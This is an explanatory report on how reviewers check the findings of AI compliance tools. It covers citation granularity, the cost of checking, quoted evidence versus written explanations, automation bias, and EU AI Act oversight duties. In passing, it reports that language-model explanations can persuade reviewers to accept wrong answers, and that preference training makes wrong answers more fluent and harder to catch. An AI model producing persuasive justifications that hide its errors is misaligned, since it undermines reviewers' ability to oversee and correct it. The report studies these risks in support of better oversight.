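Presenting findings in finer detail can also change the quality of what the reviewer receives. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to answer questions using long documents and to cite their evidence. They divided the same documents into pieces of one to 32 sentences, and each model had to cite whole pieces. To separate the effect of piece size from that of the amount of evidence, they compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text.

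Citation quality was usually best with pieces of four to eight sentences, about the length of a paragraph. The best size scored 2% to 97% higher than the finest available, depending on the model and amount of text, with a median of 40%. The answers' correctness hardly changed. In one comparison, where statements cited about 19 sentences in total, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.40 out of 1 with two-sentence pieces and 0.68 with four-sentence pieces.

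The likely reason is that one sentence often depends on another, as "He served as its CEO" did in the earlier example. A tool that has to cite single sentences may leave out one that is needed for full support.

Part of the advantage of longer citations may come from the scoring. One component counts a cited piece as relevant if it contains relevant information anywhere, so a piece of eight sentences is more likely to count than a single sentence, even though a person may have to read seven irrelevant sentences along with the relevant one. Wang and colleagues did not test people, so the results don't show which length leads to the fastest or most accurate review. A tool could avoid choosing between short and long citations by citing a paragraph and highlighting its key sentence.

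### The time cost of 36 findings

Extra findings cost little to produce. In the invoice study by Whitehouse and colleagues, an LLM review cost at most $0.13 per invoice, while a human review cost at least $4.17. Most of the cost of adding detail therefore comes from paying for the reviewer's time.

The loan-policy checker produces 36 findings for each application, so checking them all at one minute each takes 36 minutes. At the pace of the students who used the Default Assistant, about 37 seconds per requirement, it would take 22 minutes. Busy reviewers may have much less time. The pace that Worledge and colleagues report for the Los Angeles court's attorneys leaves under 20 seconds per requirement.

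In the loan-policy test, about 26 of the 36 findings on an average application were "compliant", and the other ten called for some attention. A reviewer could save time by checking only some of them. Suppose the tool has wrongly labelled one defect "compliant", and the reviewer will recognise the mistake on checking that finding:

| What the reviewer checks | Time per file | Chance of catching the missed defect |
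|---|---|---|
| All 36 findings | 36 minutes | 100% |
| The ten that call for attention and a random 13 of the others | 23 minutes | 50% |
| The ten that call for attention and a random five of the others | 15 minutes | 19% |
| Only the ten that call for attention | 10 minutes | 0% |

A small sample from one file is therefore unlikely to catch an isolated error. Sampling works better when the same error recurs across files. If the tool misjudges one particular rule in a fifth of all files, a reviewer who checks that rule in ten random files has an 89% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

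### Skimming, accepting in bulk and the value of a coarse verdict

Reviewers are likely to skim when they must get through every finding but have too little time to check each one. Accepting findings in bulk becomes tempting when errors seem too rare to be worth looking for, as with the passes in the earlier example of 1,000 privacy notices. Only about 0.5% of the tool's passes in that batch were wrong, compared with 39% of its flags. If a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, a reviewer will find a mistake about every three minutes when checking flags, but only about once every four hours when checking passes.

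Those four hours may still be worthwhile if the defect is missing collateral on a large loan. They are harder to justify for a blank field that a colleague will fill in later. The reviewer also gets little encouragement to continue, because after several hours without finding an error, they can't tell whether the tool is excellent or they are missing its mistakes.

A document-level verdict saves time mainly on documents that pass. The tool passed 400 of the 1,000 notices, and checking twelve findings on each would take 80 hours at one minute per finding. Relying on the verdict saves those 80 hours but lets 25 defective notices through. A reviewer with separate findings could get the same result by skipping every notice with no flagged findings.

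For the 600 notices that failed, the coarse verdict leaves the reviewer to find out which requirements caused the failure. Checking all twelve on each notice would take 120 hours, or longer without quoted evidence. With separate findings, the reviewer could check only the roughly 880 flags in about 15 hours, but might overlook other defects in the same notices that the tool had missed.

The saving also depends on enough documents passing. The 11 loan applications averaged three or four "non-compliant" findings each. If one such finding were enough to fail an application, most or all would probably have failed, and the bank's staff would still have had to open nearly every file.

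## Quoted evidence compared with written explanations

How long a finding takes to check depends largely on whether the tool supports it with quoted evidence, a written explanation or both.

### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations, including accounts of the AI's reasoning, are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. The paper adds that this limits what explanations can achieve, because for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

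Checking a finding is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the time that catching the error would save later, is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose, for illustration, that one finding in ten is wrong and an uncaught error takes 15 minutes to put right. A check is then worth up to 90 seconds, so a reviewer has reason to check a quoted sentence if that takes 25 seconds, but not to search Fernhill's notice for three minutes.

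A persuasive explanation instead changes the reviewer's estimate of p, the chance that a finding is wrong. It might convince the reviewer that only one finding in fifty is wrong when the true rate is one in ten. The reviewer then thinks the check is worth only 18 seconds of their time and skips it, even with the quotation on the screen. A justification therefore helps when it makes checking take less time than doing the task, but does harm when it only makes checking seem unnecessary.

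Earlier research supports the part of this argument about the effort of checking. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found people relied less on wrong predictions when the explanations were less difficult. But an easy check can also be too narrow, as with Fernhill's cookie table.

### The same answers with passages or with an explanation

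Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, directly compared quoted passages with written explanations. They asked 162 members of the US public to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the location of a study or its main finding, and on average 30% were wrong.

One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer. The remaining group saw an explanation by a language model, which the instructions described as a different AI that would check the answer. People in these last two groups could not open the article. The main results were:

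| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The explanation does not appear to be the best choice, even though it was the fastest and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .08). The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, while a perfect reviewer would have accepted about 70%.

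The two rates together determine how many wrong answers each group caught. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then:

- acceptance: A = 0.7r + 0.3w
- accuracy: C = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting A from C gives C − A = 0.3 − 0.6w. The share of wrong answers caught, 1 − w, is therefore 0.5 + (C − A)/0.6, or about 74% with the full article, 81% with the passages and 40% with the explanation.

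These shares are arithmetic from the published averages and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. The researchers' own tests agree with them in direction, since the explanation group was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either of the other groups. For every 100 answers, the results work out like this:

| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
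|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 17 | 19 |

The explanation group made slightly more mistakes than the other groups, and its mistakes were of a different kind. It almost never rejected a right answer, but it accepted most of the wrong ones. On these figures, the explanation would be the best of the three only if rejecting a right answer were about twice as bad as accepting a wrong one. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch the tool's errors is unlikely to take that view.

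Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a more accurate tool. Suppose only 5% of the answers were wrong and each group accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Accuracy would then be 90% with the full article, 84% with the passages and 95% with the explanation. The explanation would appear to be clearly the best, although people using it would still miss about 60% of the errors and would be no more accurate overall than someone who accepted every answer.

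The explanation may not have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The signal-detection measure d′ separates this ability from a general readiness to say yes. The derived rates give a d′ of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. These values are close, though rough because they come from group averages. This suggests that the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers, while the passages made them slightly less willing.

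For short answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance. People with the explanation accepted more of these longer answers than people with the article did, and people with the passages accepted fewer.

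Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when three paragraphs are not enough to confirm it. They treat the whole comparison by answer type as exploratory. Compliance reviewers could face the same difficulty when the evidence for a requirement is spread across several places.

The passages in the experiment only supplied text, whereas the explanations also included an opinion on whether the answer was right, so some of the difference may come from that opinion rather than from the prose. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and they kept those explanations. A model told to look for errors might have helped people more, but many compliance tools also write explanations to defend their own findings.

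### Explanations with the source within reach

The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* found no such rise in over-reliance. Its 208 participants judged eight claims each, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group saw nothing else, another also received an explanation of the verdict, and the third received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

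| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in the use of the AI's verdict were not statistically significant, but a modest effect is still possible. Each group made about 276 decisions on wrong verdicts, which puts the effect of a verdict explanation between a fall of 4 percentage points and a rise of 12. The true range is probably wider, because each person made several decisions. A rise of about 33 points, the difference between the full article and the explanation in the CSIRO figures, would still have been obvious.

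*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to CSIRO's. In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

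Several design differences could explain the disagreement. The most important is probably how easily people could reach the evidence. The CSIRO participants who saw an explanation could not open the article. Kim and colleagues' participants could follow links to outside pages, but according to *Show me the evidence*, they opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. In the fact-checking experiment, the documents were one click away, and most people read them. An explanation is less likely to mislead someone who has just read the source.

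The explanations in the fact-checking experiment quoted specific phrases from the documents and described how each one affected the verdict or the certainty, whereas the CSIRO model was instructed only to justify its answer clearly. Readers in the fact-checking experiment could compare the explanations with the text almost line by line, and one participant reported, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

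The comparison groups also differed. In the fact-checking experiment, people without an explanation still saw the AI's verdict and certainty, so the explanation added only reasons. In the CSIRO experiment, the explanation added a second opinion too. Participants in the fact-checking experiment who had doubts could also ask for more research, which is easier than declaring an answer wrong. A compliance tool that forces a choice between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" is closer to the CSIRO task, while a tool with a "refer to a colleague" button is closer to the fact-checking task.

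None of these experiments varied all these features separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. In the fact-checking results, the share of people who opened all the evidence fell from 83% to under 60% when an explanation was on the screen. This did no measurable harm when there were two short documents and the verdict explanation pointed to the relevant parts. But in a 55-page court file, the explanation might leave out the decisive page, and people who didn't open all the evidence could miss it.

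The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment helped even though people rarely opened them, so their benefit needs a different explanation. *Show me the evidence* suggests that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than their content. Kim's team had vetted the sources for quality and accuracy, and seeing the names of reliable publications could have made people more careful or more confident even if they read nothing. Page references to Fernhill's own notice don't signal credibility in this way, because every finding cites the same document. A compliance tool therefore can't count on the same benefit from references that nobody opens.

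### Persuading people and informing them

An informative explanation will make people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while one that only persuades will make them accept more of both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with people who had little chance of checking the answers themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was wrong for four of the eight, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

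Each of five groups saw something different with the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

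A reasoning trace is the text that some models produce before they answer. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In the second row, for example, people accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and 74.0% of the right ones, so false trust was 58.0/(58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%.

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, so the figures do not support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increase false trust. Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing an argument for it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points and of right answers by nearly 14, so people who saw the argument were somewhat better at judging the AI.

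The arguments for and against gave the most promising result. People who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, and accepted right answers more often than the group with no explanation. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements on wrong answers. A difference of seven points could easily be due to chance, and the main part of the paper reports no significance tests.

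False trust also varied with participants' familiarity with the problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, false trust fell from 51.0% with no explanation to 35.7% with arguments for and against. When they had no idea how to solve it, the reasoning trace had the lowest rate, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% for arguments for and against. A compliance reviewer usually has the document and knows the rules, so their work is closer to the first situation. Someone reviewing a technical annex they don't understand may be in the second.

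Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of "error verifiability" that could show whether a tool's justifications expose its errors. They divide a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater (a person or another model) would judge it correctly without the justification. They then measure how often the rater judges correctly in each group when given the justification, and average the four rates. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

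Equal weights stop the easy cases from dominating the score. Imagine a reviewer who achieves these rates with a tool's justifications:

| | Would have judged correctly without the justification | Would have judged incorrectly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's finding is right | 95% | 80% |
| Tool's finding is wrong | 70% | 30% |

The verifiability score is the average of the four, or 0.69. If the tool is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer without help would have correctly judged 80% of right findings and 80% of wrong ones, overall accuracy is 89%. But the reviewer catches only 62% of the wrong findings, and the justification makes some easy errors harder to spot.

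In a small test, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but it suggests that they added little for people who could work out the problems themselves. Language models without time to reason improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justifications, so the benefit depends heavily on what the reader can do alone.

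The rest of the research used language models as raters because they agreed moderately well with the students. Models that answered correctly more often tended to give less verifiable justifications, mainly because the raters found their wrong answers harder to detect. Training a model on responses people prefer sometimes had a similar effect. For one small model, the rate at which raters caught wrong answers they would otherwise have missed fell from 0.72 to 0.60 after this training. Zhu and colleagues think the training makes wrong answers more fluent and removes clues that they are wrong.

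Simpler wording did not reliably help, although Vasconcelos and colleagues' result might suggest it would. Rewriting justifications for school-level arithmetic in plainer language lowered the score for all three models tested. Adding information worked better. On mathematics, comparing an answer with several alternatives and pointing out the disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, marking claims that a stronger model had found to be wrong raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

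These gains are modest, and mathematics and general knowledge are quite different from compliance review. But the pattern fits the argument about the effort of checking. A clearer explanation of Fernhill's defect would give the reviewer nothing new to check, while adding the cookie table from page 5 could change the decision.

### Why popular explanations may not be the most useful

People usually like explanations, even when having one does little to improve their decisions. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) studied 406 people, including professional journalists, who judged whether news articles were true. Some saw only the AI's rating, while others also saw either highlighted text with a readability score or a written explanation. Participants rated both additions as more useful and easier to understand than the AI's rating alone, with no significant difference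 between the two.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. Median accuracy was higher with the written explanations for both journalists and other participants, but individual results also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can lead to overconfidence. They do not report how often people accepted a wrong rating, so we cannot tell from their results whether the explanations caused over-reliance.

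The explanations in that study were also unusually good, because the researchers took them from human fact-checkers to simulate an ideal AI system. A compliance department that tested a tool with explanations by its best lawyers would learn whether staff liked reading them, but not what would happen when a model fluently defended a mistake.

The exam experiment shows more clearly that people can rate an explanation as helpful without judging answers more accurately. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the reasoning trace in 56.5%, yet their judgements were slightly more accurate with the trace. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may have helped them recognise that the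 answer was wrong.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates the qualities that such ratings can mix up. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, and it has utility if it helps them reach their goal. Neither quality makes it faithful. A survey that asks compliance staff whether they find the explanations clear measures only plausibility. To measure utility, the department would have to plant some wrong findings and count how many the staff catch.

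### What a quotation leaves out

Despite these risks, quotations alone are often not enough. A compliance finding combines a statement about the document with a statement about the rule. The sentence "We keep browsing data for as long as we need it" is good evidence of what Fernhill's notice contains, but it doesn't show that Article 13 requires the notice to state either a retention period or the criteria for deciding it, or why "as long as we need it" might fall short. A new employee could see that the sentence concerns retention and mark the requirement as satisfied.

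The fact-checking and data-extraction experiments mostly avoid this problem. If an article places a study in Scotland and the AI's answer is Canada, the error is clear without an explanation. The experiments' results therefore apply best to simple requirements, such as whether a notice gives a contact address, and less well to requirements that call for interpretation. For requirements that need interpretation, the tool can quote the rule next to the passage, so the reviewer can check the statement about the rule in the same way as the statement about the document.

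Some findings also depend on a step that no single passage contains. To show that a creditor sued within four years of the last payment, a tool has to compare two dates. One quotation might give a payment date of 3 May 2021 and another a filing date of 20 April 2025. The explanation "filed 13 days before the four-year limit" is quick to verify and saves the reviewer from working out the interval. A written note can also record where the tool searched for a missing item.

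Explanations can also reveal mistakes that a quotation would hide. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent, though this result rests on only three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. If a tool's explanation cites the sentence about order records as evidence that the notice covers browsing data, the reviewer can see the error. With the quotation alone, the reviewer might not know what finding it was meant to support. This advantage may shrink as models improve, if their wrong explanations contain fewer obvious flaws.

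Under-reliance is another reason to add some explanation. In the CSIRO figures, people with only the passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article. Some people in the passages-only group may have had the necessary text without seeing how it supported the answer. A sentence connecting the passages might have prevented some of these mistakes, though the experiment did not test passages and an explanation together.

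The two-sided format from the exam experiment would suit requirements on which lawyers could disagree. The argument against Fernhill's notice is that it gives no period for browsing data and no criterion that a customer could apply. The argument for it is that "as long as we need it" ties retention to the company's needs, which is arguably a criterion, if a weak one. Seeing both arguments beside the sentence from section 6, the reviewer can tell that the finding depends on how strictly to read the word "criteria", and that searching the notice further will not settle it.

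## How the apparent authority of automated output affects reviewers

Reviewers can give a finding extra weight simply because a computer produced it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that researchers had documented this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and other fields long before LLMs.

Automation bias leads reviewers to make errors of commission, where they act on a wrong finding, such as ordering Fernhill Books to rewrite a section that was fine. It also leads to errors of omission, where they miss a defect because the tool did not flag it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. They traced the omissions to lapses in attention, and the commissions to participants neglecting other available information and believing that the automated aid had better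 judgement.

### What a tidy list leaves out

In the earlier batch of 1,000 privacy notices, the tool raised 342 false flags and missed 60 of the 600 real defects. A reviewer who accepts any of those false flags makes an error of commission. Separate findings with quoted evidence help because the reviewer can compare each flag with a passage, whereas a bare "non-compliant" gives them nothing specific to question.

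More detail does not help as clearly with errors of omission. The same assumptions divide the 60 missed defects like this:

| Where the missed defect is | Number | What may keep the reviewer from finding it |
|---|---|---|
| In a notice that the tool passed | 26 | A clean result, which gives no reason to open the notice |
| In a notice that the tool failed for another reason | 34 | The other flags, which give the reviewer something else to correct |

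For the 34 defects in the second row, a bare verdict could be safer. A reviewer who sees only "non-compliant" has to read the notice to find out why, and may come across the missed defect on the way. A reviewer with a list of flags can go straight to the flagged item, correct it and close the file. But the list also includes "Requirement 7: satisfied", which a careful reviewer can check, whereas a bare verdict does not mention retention.

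A long list can also look complete when it isn't. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. People whose diagrams lacked several major causes should have put many more failures under "all other problems", but they raised their estimates only slightly, and experienced mechanics did much the same. The experiment did not involve legal documents, but a reviewer with twelve rows for Article 13 could easily forget that Article 12 also requires the notice to be easy to follow.

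The head of Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information, describes a similar gap in a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*. A model may identify the main regulation correctly but leave out an amendment, an exception or a second rule. Reviewers who check only what the answer contains will miss the omission, because everything in the answer is accurate. The example is an illustration, and the piece includes no figures on how often this happens.

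### Cues that make a finding look reliable

The simplest cue is a pass mark, such as a green tick. None of the experiments in the earlier sections showed people the same finding with and without one, so they don't measure how much a tick adds to the effect of the word "satisfied". But a column of ticks can hide the difference between rules that a loan application satisfies and rules that don't apply to it.

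A precise score suggests careful measurement. For example, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, reports that 34.21% of respondents to a survey of US banks named automation bias as the greatest human-centred risk in their use of AI, and 27.19% named misaligned incentives. These percentages match 39 and 31 answers out of 114. If 114 people answered, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the decimal places add no useful information.

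A score of 91.67% for Fernhill's notice has the same problem. It weights twelve requirements equally, so one wrong finding moves it by 8.33 points. The nearest experimental evidence is Cau and Spano's result on high and low AI confidence, but those experiments did not test whether people find "91.67%" more persuasive than "about 90%".

Legal phrasing is harder to assess because it can help the reviewer as well as impress them. Compare these two versions of a finding on Fernhill's notice:

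- "The notice does not say how long the company keeps browsing data."
- "The notice fails to specify the storage period, or the criteria used to determine it, pursuant to Article 13(2)(a)."

The citation in the second version is useful because the reviewer can look up Article 13(2)(a) and see that criteria are an alternative to a fixed period. The words "pursuant to" and "fails to specify" add only formality. The volunteers who preferred CALLM's rationales to GPT-4o's were judging whole rationales, so their preference doesn't isolate the effect of legal wording. Experimental evidence of that effect is missing here too.

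Evidence on fluent prose is stronger. People in the CSIRO experiment trusted the AI's answers more when they saw a written explanation. The certainty of the wording also matters. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

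ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 270 chief financial officers surveyed by Datarails, a software company, named confident answers based on incorrect data as their most common frustration with AI. They had evidently caught some of these answers, so the figure measures their frustration, not how many they missed.

Citations can add authority even when nobody follows them. They do not always increase over-reliance. In Kim and colleagues' later experiment, links reduced it even though people rarely opened them. Nobody has isolated the effect of an unopened citation to the document under review, such as "section 6, page 4", which every finding on Fernhill's notice could carry.

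Some people treat agreement between two tools as confirmation. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 36% of UK business leaders surveyed by the research company GWI checked AI output with a different AI tool. Cross-checking this way catches some errors, but not the many that models share.

### Vigilance when the tool is usually right

As a tool improves, a reviewer's checks find mistakes less often. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade publication *American Banker*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored employees miss the mistakes of a model that is right most of the time.

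Laboratory research gives some reason to worry that reviewers will become complacent about automated findings. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Much of the research concerned people monitoring aircraft systems and similar equipment. Compliance reviewers can usually pause and reread a document, which may help, but a queue of other files competes for their attention in the same way.

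A good record can also lead a reviewer to trust a tool too early. Suppose a tool gets 3% of its findings wrong. The chance that 100 findings are all correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about one in 20 reviewers who each check 100 findings would see no errors. That reviewer might reasonably feel that the tool no longer needs checking. But if each notice contains twelve findings, about 31% of notices would still contain at least one error.

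Short trials, such as the four-hour session with law students, say little about this kind of decline.

### Deadlines, overrides and blame

Reviewers also have practical reasons to agree with a tool. Accepting a finding may take one click, while rejecting it may require a written reason. If each written reason takes two minutes, rejecting four of the 36 findings on a loan file adds eight minutes. A manager who measures only files per day will see a slower reviewer, even if all four rejections were correct.

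Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), which covers 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders, found that executives were pushing the adoption of AI tools faster than compliance teams could keep up. More than 83% of the respondents used AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong governance framework. An employee under this pressure may hesitate to report that a new tool is slowing the work down.

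Expecting blame for a mistake can push reviewers towards either accepting or overriding a tool's finding. A reviewer can blame the tool after accepting a wrong finding, but not after overriding a correct one. Yet business leaders disagree about who should answer for a bad AI-informed decision. When GWI surveyed leaders in the UK, 34% said the responsibility was shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output.

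Personal responsibility can improve checking, depending on what reviewers are held responsible for. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. A reviewer who is accountable mainly for speed doesn't have the same incentive to check carefully.

Compliance officers face personal consequences. CUBE's *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026) counts 96 enforcement actions against individuals in the first nine months of 2026, with penalties totaling about $59 million. CUBE, which sells compliance software, does not link these cases to AI. The threat of penalties could make reviewers check more carefully, or it could make agreeing with an approved tool seem safest.

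### Old decisions that nobody looks at again

A recent banking case shows how a past decision can acquire authority without anyone examining it again. On 13 October 2026, US regulators penalized Bank of America $1.2 billion for breaching anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules. The lawyers Crowley and Priamursky (2026) explain one of the problems in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*. The bank's monitoring system automatically released a payment if its alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive.

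One analyst's mistake could therefore become a permanent rule. The system also set certain risk factors to zero for some exempt customers. From 2019 to 2023, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity it captured never reached an investigator. The bank had too few staff to handle the alerts that did go forward, and in 2024 it had a backlog of 200,000 unassigned alerts.

The bank's system followed fixed rules, and it is unclear whether AI was involved. This also isn't automation bias in the narrow sense, because nobody looked at the released payments and trusted the system's judgement about them. But document review could fail in much the same way. If a reviewer wrongly dismissed the flag on "as long as we need it" in Fernhill's notice, and the tool applied that dismissal to every notice with the same phrase, later reviewers would see no flag and no sign that a colleague's decision had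 removed it.

Many firms have people review AI output but don't test how well the arrangement works. In the survey of 261 compliance professionals and clients reported in ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), 60% of firms had continuous human review of AI output and another 26% had occasional review, but only 38% had a formal programme for testing the output. Although 81% of respondents thought their oversight matched the risk, only 51% were confident they could produce documents to prove it at short notice. ACA, which advises financial firms on compliance, warns that human review without clear criteria can become "a procedural exercise".

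### A survey that links skipped checks to fines

Compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are "nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine" as teams that don't, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, Compliance Week, November 2026).

The figure probably comes from a survey that Wright (2026) described four weeks earlier in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*. The respondents were sustainability leaders and compliance, legal, and health and safety staff at multinational companies. Wright reports that 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. The article begins with Enhesa's counts of regulatory changes, which suggests that Enhesa ran the survey. But only the subject and timing connect the two articles, so neither the match nor Enhesa's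 role is confirmed.

If the survey is Enhesa's, the company has a commercial interest in the result. Enhesa promotes its own AI compliance tools as accurate and reliable, and its chief executive's opinion piece warns against "generic models". The figure may still be right, but this interest is a reason to see the number of teams in each group and the exact questions before relying on it.

Even a well-run survey could produce this ratio without any effect of checking. Imagine 400 teams, half of them overstretched and half well staffed. In each half, teams that check AI output receive fines just as often as teams that don't:

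| | Teams that skip checks | Fined | Teams that check | Fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstretched | 160 | 32 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Well staffed | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 160 | 4 (2.5%) |
| All teams | 200 | 33 (16.5%) | 200 | 12 (6%) |

Overall, teams that skip checks are 2.75 times as likely to be fined, which is "nearly three times". The whole difference comes from staffing, because overstretched teams both skip checks and make other mistakes. Company size, industry or the number of countries a company operates in could have the same effect.

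Timing is another problem, because regulators often impose fines years after the conduct, as they did with Bank of America. A fine that a team reports in 2026 may concern work done before it used AI. Enhesa's chief executive also notes in the opinion piece that a company can use AI for a year before any harm shows. The survey also seems to be about regulatory guidance, meaning AI answers on what the law requires. A team could accept those answers too readily and still check every finding on its contracts.

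None of this rules out a causal link, and unchecked errors probably do lead to some fines. To show the link, researchers would have to trace specific fines to AI errors that a check would have caught, or compare similar teams before and after a change in how they check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act names automation bias and, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), those people must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

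These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. For AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

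Most of the tools in the earlier sections would probably fall outside Article 14, because coverage depends on the use and not on how much reviewers trust the output:

| Use of the tool | Likely position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Checking privacy notices or commercial contracts | Not listed |
| Checking business loan files | Not listed, because the entry on creditworthiness concerns natural persons |
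| Helping a court to interpret facts and apply the law, as the Default Assistant might if an EU court adopted it | Listed |
| Monitoring or evaluating employees' behaviour, including for disciplinary decisions | Listed |

A listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if the tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, does not materially influence the decision, and does not profile people. A provider might claim this exemption for a tool that only collects passages for a judge, but would have more difficulty if the tool also recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied".

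Companies may not know which of their own uses are on the list. Ethisphere, a business-ethics consultancy that surveyed 134 organisations in mid-2026, advises compliance departments to start recording their AI use now, since some of it may fall under Annex III. An obvious candidate is a tool for assessing employees in internal investigations.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that matter. The provider controls the system's design, but automation bias is also caused by motivation and working conditions, which the deployer largely controls. A provider could display a clear warning about over-reliance on every screen, but if the deployer allows 20 seconds per finding, the reviewer may be fully aware of the risk and have no time to act on it.

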